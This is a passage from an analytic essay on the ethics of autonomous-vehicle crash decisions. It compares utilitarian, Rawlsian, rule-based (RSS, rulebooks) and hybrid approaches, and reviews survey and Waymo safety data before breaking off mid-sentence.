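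Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would support the survival lottery, since anyone is more likely to need an organ than to be killed for theirs. A utilitarian could answer that the lottery would make people terrified of doctors and give them less reason to look after their own organs. These are good reasons not to introduce it, but they make the wrongness of killing a healthy person depend on how frightened everyone else would be. Some utilitarians would accept that, while critics think it is what is wrong with the theory.

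Harsanyi's argument also supports choosing instructions for all future crashes at once, which differs slightly from act utilitarianism. People who don't know their place in those crashes would want the instructions that lead to the least harm after everyone has adapted to them. Under those instructions, the car might ignore helmets and keep off the pavement. A planner that minimises harm in each emergency takes helmet use as given, so it would count hitting the helmeted rider as preventing 0.3 of an expected death.

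Incentive effects are consequences, so in principle the planner could include them. In the example, if all riders stop wearing helmets, the 100 decisions together cause 30 more deaths than if they had kept wearing them, or 0.3 per decision, which cancels the benefit even before counting other crashes. But one more collision with a helmeted rider will probably not change anyone's habits. It might have a small chance of making the news and changing them, in which case its expected effect could be close to the average of 0.3 deaths. A planner that predicts only two seconds ahead could not estimate this effect.

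Engineers can make the estimate in advance because they choose the software for thousands of cars at once. Releasing the software is a single act that causes all 100 collisions and any change in riders' habits. The utilitarian replies are therefore much stronger for the engineers' choice than for the car's, which is one reason to judge a whole driving policy rather than each manoeuvre.

Researchers also disagree about whether crash settings should exist. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and compulsory settings, while *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) argues for a mixture of the two. But leaving out the setting doesn't avoid the choice because, as Hübner and White point out, a car will do something in an unavoidable crash even if no one ever discussed what it should do.

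### Protecting whoever is worst off

Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, but thought they would protect the worst position rather than maximise the average. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) turns this into a procedure for crashes. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, finds the lowest probability for each action, and picks the action whose lowest probability is highest. If two actions tie, it compares the next-lowest probabilities, and so on. Unlike the maximin term in the Munich planner, this procedure accounts for how likely each death is.

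Suppose that at the bend the pavement is blocked, so the car can only carry on or hit the wall.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each of the five people's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100% | 15% | 15% | 4.25 |
| Hit the wall | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |

Under Leben's rule, the car carries on because the lowest chance of survival is then 15%, compared with 10% if it hits the wall. This five-point improvement comes with more than three extra deaths on average. If all the deaths were certain, the lowest chance would be zero for both actions. The choice would then depend on the next-lowest chance, which would be zero for carrying on and 100% for hitting the wall, so the car would save the five. It is difficult to see why giving everyone a slight chance of survival should reverse the answer.

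The rule also leaves out how many people face each risk. A car following it would expose a thousand people to a 1% chance of death each rather than expose one person to a 1.1% chance, even though the first option has ten expected deaths and the second has 0.011.

The underlying problem is that a chance of survival isn't the sort of good that Rawls had in mind. Someone with the smallest income under a fair arrangement still has that income, whereas someone with a 15% chance of survival usually dies. Choosing between survival probabilities means choosing between gambles, and on the standard theory of rational choice, a small enough chance of a very bad outcome can be worth taking. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people would have an 85% chance of surviving if the car hit the wall and a 29% chance if it carried on. If she is self-interested, as Leben assumes, she has no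 reason to prefer that the car carry on.

Rawls replied to Harsanyi that people in the original position have no basis for assigning probabilities to the places they might occupy. That may be reasonable when they are choosing the basic institutions of a society, but it is less convincing for a car that has calculated the probabilities and can count the people. Maximin protects individuals from being used for small benefits to many others, but in unavoidable crashes this protection can lead to much greater total harm.

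### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked people whether a car should kill its own passengers to save more lives. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 with 1,928 participants, who all lived in the United States and were paid 25 cents each. The researchers discarded the answers of people who failed an attention check, usually about 10%.

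In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% said that it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives that could be saved.

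The third survey asked 259 people about buying such a car, and asked some of them to imagine a family member riding with them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which ran a version of this study on language models, describes a car on a bridge with 20 pedestrians suddenly in its path. The car can either kill them or plunge into the river with everyone on board. Even with a relative in the car, the average participant leaned towards calling it moral to sacrifice the passengers. But the median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

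The fourth survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points between different kinds of software. Software that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as software to buy themselves. In the fifth, 376 people were more willing to legally require such sacrifices of software than of human drivers, though on average they opposed both requirements. In the sixth, 393 people gave a median likelihood of buying a self-driving car of 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

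The preferences don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can think a sacrifice is right and still be unwilling to make it, as most people are with giving away a kidney. But they create the situation Gogoll and Müller described, in which everyone wants other people's cars to minimise harm. Hübner and White note that Gogoll and Müller cited these surveys as evidence that the public would accept compulsory harm minimisation, although most participants opposed it.

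Bonnefon and colleagues warn that compulsion could cost more lives than it saves, because people who refuse to buy the cars would go on driving themselves. Let *h* be the share of road deaths that self-driving cars prevent on the journeys they take over, and *e* the additional share that they prevent by minimising casualties in unavoidable crashes. If deaths fall in proportion to the number of cars in use, compulsion saves lives only when

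$$s_c\,(h+e) > s_f\,h, \quad \text{that is, when } \frac{s_c}{s_f} > \frac{h}{h+e},$$

where *s*<sub>c</sub> is the share of journeys in self-driving cars with compulsion and *s*<sub>f</sub> the share without it. The paper quotes a forecast that the cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. If *h* is 0.9, then *e* can't be more than 0.1. So even if these sacrifices somehow prevented every remaining death, compulsion would be worthwhile only if it put off fewer than one buyer in ten. If they prevented one death in a thousand, which may still be generous, it could put off no more than about one buyer in 900.

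An act utilitarian minister might therefore allow cars that protect their passengers, while believing that such a car acts wrongly whenever it kills five people to save one. This is consistent because the minister and the car have different options.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. People's ratings on a survey scale may not predict which cars they buy, and the researchers said that attitudes might change as people got used to the subject. People who hail a driverless taxi don't choose its software, and probably few of them ask about it. A car that openly protects its passengers whatever the harm to others could also put people off. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz met considerable public criticism after announcing that its cars would put their occupants first.

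### The Moral Machine

Three of the same researchers took part in a far larger study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). It used a website in ten languages where visitors decided what a car with failed brakes should do. In each of a session's 13 scenarios, the visitor clicked on the preferable of two outcomes. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

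Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a character was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old, which means that visitors spared the young about three times in four when the two were directly opposed. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men and people of higher status over people of lower status. The 130 countries with at least 100 participants fell into three clusters with noticeably different priorities.

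An engineer should be very cautious about using these results as weights in a utility function. The participants were self-selected visitors to the website, and they were told exactly who would die, information a real car never has. They also had to pick one of two outcomes, so someone who thought age should make no difference could express that only through choices that happened to cancel out over several scenarios. Hübner and White add that such pictures generally show everyone on the road or stepping onto it. If nobody in them is clearly uninvolved, the answers can't show whether people would protect bystanders even if more people died as a result.

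A representative survey with better questions would still only show what people prefer. Evans and colleagues point out that common opinion can contain prejudice and selfishness, and the preference for people of high status is an obvious example. They also think people won't accept a car whose behaviour strays too far from public expectations. For an act utilitarian, the data are mainly useful for predicting public anger, which could delay a technology that saves lives. Awad and colleagues don't recommend simply following the majority either, but they warn governments to expect a backlash if a car follows a rule that sacrifices children, whatever the reasons for that rule.

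### What experts think

Few of these surveys included the people who design the cars. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, of whom 33 had worked directly on self-driving vehicles and three were regulators, and gave them two scenarios. In one, a car must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details, for example by adding people or altering their ages, to find out what would change each expert's mind.

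Seventeen of the experts appealed to the number of lives. Ten said the car should follow the rules of the road. Ten referred to who was responsible for the risk, and eight of these refused to let the car mount the pavement, however many occupants it had, because the occupants had accepted the risks of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Five wanted to consider whether the people were good or valuable to society, and three insisted on protecting the occupants. Some experts gave more than one reason, and six avoided the question.

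Milford and colleagues call these opinions broadly utilitarian, which seems too strong when only 17 of 46 experts appealed to numbers. Some of the 17 also gave practical reasons, such as one person's movements being easier to predict than a group's. One of them used numbers to argue against the utilitarian answer, comparing it, as Hübner and White do, to taking a healthy person's organs. The interviews are useful for the reasons the experts gave, but the interviewers asked each expert different follow-up questions, so the counts can't show how common each view is in the industry.

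Milford and colleagues also describe a 2023 survey by Sui, with 460 participants. People favoured saving the greater number when only pedestrians were at risk, but became much more protective of themselves when they imagined being in the car. They preferred software that treated the two situations differently, both as a design and as a purchase. This fits the 2015 results and suggests that the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy persisted.

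### The German rules

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving, which Milford and colleagues call the first government guideline on such crashes. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also bars those who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

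Researchers disagree about whether the rules allow a car to sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues say the rules leave this open. Milford and colleagues say the rules reject sacrificing innocent people for others, and cite the statement in rule 2 that protecting people comes before "all other utilitarian considerations". That statement seems to put safety before benefits such as faster travel, so it doesn't settle which people to protect. Rule 9 is better evidence for their reading, but it also contains support for Awad and colleagues' reading.

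One way to make rule 9 consistent is to distinguish programming cars in advance from choosing between particular victims. When engineers write software that generally reduces injuries, nobody knows yet whom it will save or kill, and almost everyone's risk may fall. Weighing five particular people against one at the moment of the crash would be offsetting. This reading is close to Harsanyi's argument but adds a fixed protection for bystanders. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because software written in advance to hit fewer people will make the same comparison in a crash.

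The ban on considering personal features conflicts with Moral Machine respondents' strong preference for sparing the young and with the utilitarian case for counting years of life. It would not obviously cover helmets, because wearing one is a choice rather than a personal feature. At the bend, the rules would keep the car off the pavement, because the woman there is not involved. They don't settle whether it should hit the wall and kill its passenger or carry on into the five people.

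## Should each manoeuvre be judged by its consequences, or the whole driving policy?

The Munich planner stops calculating after two seconds, but act utilitarianism sets no time limit on which consequences count. If a car brakes hard for a plastic bag, it may be bumped from behind, its passenger may never order another driverless taxi, and the following driver may leave more room next time. Most of these effects come long after the two seconds are over, and some depend on what thousands of other cars do.

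For two manoeuvres *a* and *b*, the difference in expected utility has two parts:

$$\Delta EU = \big(E[U_{\le T}\mid a]-E[U_{\le T}\mid b]\big) + \big(E[U_{>T}\mid a]-E[U_{>T}\mid b]\big)$$

Here *T* is the planner's time horizon. The planner calculates only the first bracket, but it still picks the better manoeuvre if the second bracket is zero or too small to reverse the result.

### Lenman's cluelessness argument

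The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialism fails because nobody can know the long-term effects of an act. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reconstructs the argument with three premises: we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be, under consequentialism those effects determine what we ought to do, and an adequate moral theory must be able to guide action. The conclusion is that consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

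Driving illustrates the first premise. Every car trip speeds up or slows down other people's journeys by a few seconds. Sooner or later this changes when some couple conceives, so a different child is born. That child's choices alter other people's timing, and after some centuries the population is entirely different. A single trip may therefore lead to or prevent the birth of a dictator.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* apply the argument to the Holocaust, which also changed who was born later. A consequentialist could therefore hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. He obviously did, so on this argument consequentialism must be false.

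This conclusion only follows if rightness depends on actual consequences. A car has to use expected ones, and Chappell argues that effects nobody can foresee give no reason to prefer either option. Saving a child still has an expected value of one life saved. Lenman had several objections to this reply:

- He thought it relied on a principle of indifference, which gives unknown possibilities equal probability and runs into well-known difficulties. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), answers that reasoning from indifference is much less of a problem in simple cases. It would be strange to think that waiting at a junction is more likely to produce a dictator than to prevent one.
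- He thought that one life would be a drop in the ocean next to the unknown effects. Chappell replies that the size of the drop is what matters. A cyclist's death is as bad as it was before anyone thought about the year 3000.
- He called it sophistry to treat total ignorance like the knowledge that an act will make no difference. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, accepts that ignorance should make us more anxious and keener to find out more. But if we can't find out more, it gives us no reason to choose differently.

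Chappell also rejects the third premise. If the fate of the world depended on which way someone pulled a lever, and they had no clue which way was better, the outcome would still matter. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, similarly thinks the argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in an external world.

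These replies seem good enough for the timing of conceptions. They are weaker for what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where we have reasons to expect a systematic effect in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. For example, cheap driverless taxis might reduce crashes per kilometre but increase the kilometres driven, and they might lead people to move further from work. A commenter on the forum post doubts that any single set of probabilities for such cases could be justified over all the others. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks.

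The MIT notes also mention the option of narrowing the idea of a consequence. In everyday speech, someone else's voluntary action often breaks the causal chain, so later effects wouldn't count as consequences of the original act. But this would be a bad rule for cars. If a car stops without warning and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, the engineers should certainly count the collision as a consequence of the stop, even though the swerve was voluntary.

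### Where the planner can stop counting

So a utilitarian can justify a cut-off when the expected effects beyond it are about equal for every option, or when working them out would cost more than it gained. For accidental effects on future generations, both are true. For the next minute of traffic, often neither is. A car that finishes its two seconds on the wrong side of the road is in a worse position than one that finishes them in its own lane, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers can correct for this by adding a final term to the planner's cost:

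$$J = \sum_{t\le T} c_t + V(s_T)$$

where *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the cost at each moment and *V*(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) is an estimate, prepared in advance, of the further cost of being in situation *s*<sub>*T*</sub>.

Each manoeuvre has a tiny effect on trust, imitation and delayed adoption, but these effects can all go the same way, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Across a fleet, they may add up to more than the effects the planner does count. The developer can try to estimate them by releasing a change to a few cars and watching how people respond.

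Lenman would object that the developer is clueless too. According to the MIT notes, he thought only a decision procedure's actual results could justify it, and nobody knows those either. The notes suggest that an act might instead be right because of its expected consequences, in which case the procedure would not need that justification. The developer would then need reasonable evidence that her software will do better than the alternatives, which she can have without knowing who will be alive in 2500.

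### Crossing a solid line

Suppose a van has broken down in a self-driving car's lane, and the centre line is solid. The car can wait ten minutes for a tow truck or cross the line. As in the overtaking example, a head-on collision counts as about 16 million minutes of delay, so crossing is better if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 1.6 million. The planner detects no oncoming traffic and estimates the chance at 1 in 4 million, which is equivalent to four minutes of delay, so the car crosses.

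Now suppose that in one such case in a hundred, a dip in the road hides oncoming cars. The planner's estimate is still 1 in 4 million, but the true chance is 1 in 10,000. On average, crossing then costs about 20 minutes, twice as much as waiting. Three programs would do as follows:

| Program | Average cost per blocked lane |
|---|---|
| Always wait | 10 minutes |
| Cross whenever the estimated risk is below 1 in 1.6 million | 20 minutes |
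| Cross only with an unbroken view of the road surface for a set distance, and otherwise wait | 4 minutes |

The planner's errors do disproportionate damage here. If it overestimates the risk, it waits and someone loses ten minutes, but if it underestimates the risk, it crosses, so its crossings include every case in which it wrongly classified the road as clear. Highway engineers also tend to paint solid lines where visibility is poor, so the line is evidence of a danger that the sensors may have missed.

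An act utilitarian could reply that this only shows that the planner's probabilities are wrong. If they accounted for the dips, the planner would estimate the average risk at 1 in 800,000 and wait. That's true, but a planner can learn about the dips only from a great many blocked lanes or from a crash, while a rule about visibility needs much less data.

Repetition makes the mistake worse. A human driver who misjudges the dip once may remember it, but a thousand cars with the same software will misjudge it in the same way every time a van breaks down there, until someone changes the code.

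People also need to predict what the car will do. A planner that weighs crossing against waiting afresh each time may cross when it estimates the risk at 1 in 1.7 million and wait when it estimates 1 in 1.5 million, though nobody watching could tell the two situations apart. If the car always waits unless it has a long clear view, oncoming drivers can learn what to expect, which makes every crossing a little safer. This benefit comes from the whole fleet behaving consistently, so a planner that compares only this crossing with this wait leaves it out.

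But predictable driving isn't always cautious. In Kim and colleagues' example, drivers in some places wait for a gap before joining a main road, while in others they pull out and everyone makes room. A car that pulls out where drivers usually wait surprises people, and one that waits for a large gap where drivers usually pull out may wait for a long time.

### Releasing the software is an act

The act utilitarian can answer, as in the helmet case, that releasing the software is itself an act. The developer's alternatives are the different programs she could release, and she should choose

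$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} E[U \mid \text{release } \pi]$$

where π is a driving policy and *U* covers everything that follows from releasing it, including how other drivers adapt. In the example, she should release the program with the visibility rule. If cars misjudge exceptions often enough, she should make the rule absolute, so that the planner can't override it however good a particular crossing looks. Rules about when a car has to stop can have the same justification.

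Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a simulator can be accurate for one driving policy and misleading for the next. Suppose the new policy does something odd once in a hundred million times, confusing human drivers and causing a crash. A simulator that engineers checked against the old policy may not reproduce that confusion. Estimates of a whole policy's effects therefore have their own errors, which may be harder to notice than a planner's errors about a single manoeuvre.

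If she has become a rule utilitarian, she can avoid Smart's charge of rule worship by adding exceptions, such as one for a passenger having a heart attack. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that such exceptions make rule utilitarianism equivalent to act utilitarianism, because anyone who follows the improved rule will do what an act utilitarian would do.

Lyons's argument considers the effects of following a rule but leaves out the drawbacks of having one, which are considerable in software. Every exception needs sensors that can recognise when it applies and tests to check that it works, and each makes the car harder for other people to predict. The developer should stop adding exceptions when the next one would cause more harm through mistakes than it would prevent. Many modern rule utilitarians say something similar about rules for people, who can learn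 and remember only a limited number.

*Ethics of automated vehicles* is closer to Smart's position. It discusses speeding and mounting the pavement, and argues that automated cars should be able to break traffic rules to minimise safety risk. It also argues that writing special traffic rules for them would be inappropriate, and proposes "ethical goal functions" instead. Such a function would help in the heart attack case, but it would also bring back the problem of the dip in the road unless it allowed for the planner's own errors.

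Harsanyi defended rule utilitarianism because it takes account of how rules affect people's expectations and incentives. If a developer includes those effects in *U*, this argument gives her no reason to switch to rule utilitarianism. But the theories still differ in two ways.

Act and rule utilitarians can disagree about a single manoeuvre. Say the passenger is having a heart attack, the program has no exception for it, and the car waits although crossing would have had the best expected result. A rule utilitarian says the car was right to wait. An act utilitarian says waiting was wrong, even though the developer was right to release the program. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, deny that machines make moral decisions. If they are right, the car performed no act for the utilitarians to disagree about. The utilitarians could still disagree about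 whether a remote operator should press a button that lets the car cross.

The other difference, which has practical effects, is that a rule utilitarian asks which rules would be best if they were generally accepted, while the developer has to release her software into the traffic that exists. If all cars exchanged radio signals, the best rule for junctions might be to drive through at speed in an agreed order. If only one car in fifty could do so, following that rule would cause many crashes. A rule utilitarian can add the condition "if enough others follow this rule", but then the best rule depends on actual conditions, as it does for the act utilitarian.

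### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, designed a set of rules that avoids the need to look far ahead. The rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), express five common-sense principles mathematically. A car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. It should be careful where it can't see, and it should avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

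Under the first rule, a car has to keep at least this distance from the one ahead:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*<sub>*r*</sub> and *v*<sub>*f*</sub>, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub>, and the rear car accelerates at *a*<sub>acc</sub> until it responds, then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. The plus sign means that a negative answer counts as zero. With both cars at 50 km/h, a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 5 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the distance is 17 metres.

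If the gap gets any shorter, the car has to brake after its response time until the distance is safe again. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The car starts from a safe position, and the required response always ends in a safe position or a full stop, so no crash can occur in between. The car can therefore rule out these crashes indefinitely by checking only the present moment. It can also calculate the response each nearby vehicle requires separately and follow the strictest one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified versions of the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

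RSS can also be used to calculate how far ahead the car must see to pass the broken-down van. Suppose the car passes at 20 km/h and spends 4.5 seconds in the other lane while a human driver approaches at 50 km/h. Each takes a second to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, then the car brakes at 5 m/s² and the human at 3 m/s². The RSS formula for vehicles travelling in opposite directions gives a safe distance of 69 metres. The two vehicles close another 88 metres during the pass, so the car needs a clear view of about 157 metres, or about 258 metres if oncoming traffic is travelling at 80 km/h.

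An act utilitarian could accept all this as a good approximation, but RSS, unlike harm minimisation, divides situations into safe and dangerous regardless of how likely a crash is or how many people it would hurt. A car keeps the same distance from an empty lorry as from a full minibus with the same brakes. The important tradeoff, between safety and traffic flow, depends on the parameters. If *b*<sub>max</sub> is infinite, the car has to treat everything ahead as if it were standing still, and the required distance rises from 17 metres to 29. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to set reasonable values. A utilitarian regulator would set them by weighing crashes against delay, so the car wouldn't have to repeat that calculation many times a second.

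The second departure matters more in an emergency. Suppose a lorry drifts into the car's lane, and the car can escape a fatal crash only by scraping the vehicle on its other side. RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre only if it respects the car's duties to everyone else, and scraping that vehicle wouldn't. The car may brake, but it may not cause a small crash to prevent a large one. RSS is designed so that the car never causes an accident. If everyone obeyed it and its assumptions held, there would be no accidents, but for now a utilitarian also has to count the ones other people cause.

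### Ordered rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a more flexible design from nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the measure might be the number of seconds above the limit. For harm to people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook ranks these rules, though it can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

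In one example, an obstacle is in the car's lane. Getting past it has the highest priority and keeping the path short has the lowest.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Squeeze past | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line | No | No | Yes |
| Cross further over | No | No | Yes |

The car squeezes past if keeping to the lane ranks above clearance, and crosses the line by the shorter path if clearance ranks higher. If the rulebook ranks neither higher, the developer may choose either. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals.

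When every rule has its own rank, the rulebook is a strict priority ordering. With lane keeping first, the car would pass a cyclist within a hand's breadth to keep its wheels off the line. A more sensible order can cause the same problem in less obvious cases. Developers can soften the ordering by giving several rules the same rank and adding them up with weights, which turns that rank into an ordinary cost function. A rulebook whose single rule was to minimise the expected loss of wellbeing would be an act-utilitarian planner, so a rulebook departs from utilitarianism only because of the rules and rankings people choose.

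A test by Censi and colleagues shows such a departure. Their simulated car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It could not stop in time. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranked crashes that were the car's own fault as worse than crashes caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

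An act utilitarian would prefer the swerve if the lower speed meant less harm. The fault rule might still be better as a policy, because drivers who keep to their own lane could then rely on self-driving cars to stay out of it. This argument is plausible here because the difference in harm was probably small at around 15 km/h or less. But the ranking would still favour staying in lane if that killed someone and swerving only bent a bumper. Censi and colleagues think that rankings involving safety and liability should come from public regulation, not engineers.

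### Utility within limits

Hybrid theories keep utility maximisation but limit the acts it can choose from. Kim and colleagues require an act to pass two tests and to produce at least as much expected utility as any other act that passes them. The first test, generalisation, requires the agent to be able to believe that her reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons did the same. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to save time fails this test, because if all ambulance drivers did so, other drivers would ignore sirens and using one would no longer save time.

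It's often unclear which reasons a person is really acting on. This is easier to tell with software, at least when engineers can read its conditions, and thousands of cars will act on the same ones. But the developer already counts the effects of a fleet that always uses its sirens, so the test often repeats a calculation she has to do anyway. The test adds something when her fleet is too small to change how other drivers respond to sirens. An act utilitarian might then allow the extra siren use, while the test still forbids it.

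The second test is respect for autonomy, which forbids acts that the agent must believe are incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. Suppose a pedestrian dashes in front of a car, with another car close behind. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure her. Braking might cause a rear-end crash, but the driver can rationally believe that it won't, so Kim and colleagues conclude that he should brake. They don't compare the expected harms, because only braking passes the test.

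Most utilitarians would brake too, but the two approaches can disagree if the numbers change. Suppose that not braking would certainly kill the pedestrian, and braking has a 90% chance of killing two people in the car behind. Braking then causes 1.8 expected deaths, compared with one for not braking. Braking still passes the autonomy test, because a safe outcome is possible, though unlikely. A test that treats a 10% chance of avoiding a crash like a 99.9% chance is poorly suited to driving, where almost every choice involves probabilities.

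Evans and colleagues also draw on Kant and Mill to restrict an optimising planner, and aim for a car whose operations people will see as minimally harmful. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024) proposes "Augmented Utilitarianism", which combines the aim of minimising harm with ideas from deontology (the ethics of duties) and virtue ethics.

*Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles* (Kasap, 2025) proposes that the law should impose a hybrid. Kasap's compulsory settings would prioritise minimising overall damage, forbid discrimination by characteristics such as sex, wealth, age and race, and require cars' life-and-death decisions to be explainable. He wants regulation before self-driving cars are widespread, because cars that put their occupants first could otherwise gain a competitive advantage and become the norm.

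An act utilitarian lawmaker could support most of this, even the ban on using age. Explainability is a harder choice, because Kasap also wants flexible machine learning, and a learned planner that nobody can explain might injure fewer people than an explainable one. If there were good evidence that it did, the lawmaker would need to show that explanations prevent enough harm in other ways to make up for the extra injuries, for instance by helping engineers find faults before they spread through a fleet.

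## How can we tell whether self-driving cars reduce casualties?

To choose between driving policies by their consequences, people need to know how many casualties each one leads to. For a fleet already on the road, an act utilitarian would compare the casualties in a city such as Phoenix with the casualties it would have had without the cars. Nobody can observe the second number, because the same people can't also make the same trips on the same days by some other means.

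Researchers can break the comparison into parts and estimate some of them:

$$\text{casualties prevented} = r_h M_h - r_s M_s - E$$

Here *r*<sub>*h*</sub> and *r*<sub>*s*</sub> are the casualties per mile of human driving and self-driving, *M*<sub>*s*</sub> is the distance the self-driving cars cover, and *M*<sub>*h*</sub> is the distance people would otherwise have driven. *E* is any harm outside the cars' own crashes, such as a death caused by a self-driving car blocking an ambulance. Nearly all the evidence is about *r*<sub>*h*</sub> and *r*<sub>*s*</sub>.

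### The results so far

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The main independent study of them, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The study compared the taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

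The researchers spent most of their effort making the crash counts comparable. During those years, companies had to tell the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, about almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers started with 1,692 company reports and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cars under manual control, and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736 incidents. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

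The driverless Waymos had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

Press reports give different values for the main figure. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports roughly 65% fewer crashes "last year", but the study contains no such result and its data stop at the end of 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives 68%, so 68% is the figure to use.

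Waymo publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. These rates and the reported reduction imply that Waymo's cars had three such crashes, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

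| Who produced the figure | What it counts | Driverless miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, not yet peer-reviewed | Police-reportable crashes | 50 million | 68% |
| IIHS, not yet peer-reviewed | Injury crashes | 50 million | 81% |
| Waymo | Injury crashes | 271.3 million | 82% |
| Waymo | Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 82% |
| Waymo | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 95% |
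| Waymo researchers, peer-reviewed | Suspected serious injuries | 56.7 million | 85% |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 25 million | 92% |

eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the peer-reviewed results. The study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re was still under review when Waymo described it. An earlier, peer-reviewed study led by Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

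Peer review doesn't make a company's research independent, and even IIHS had to get the mileage from Waymo, because no law requires companies to publish it. But an error in that mileage could fully account for Waymo's lower police-reportable crash rate only if its cars had driven under 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

People also object that 50 million miles is tiny next to the 222 billion that human drivers covered in the same places. This matters less than it seems to. The interval for the ratio of the two rates is approximately

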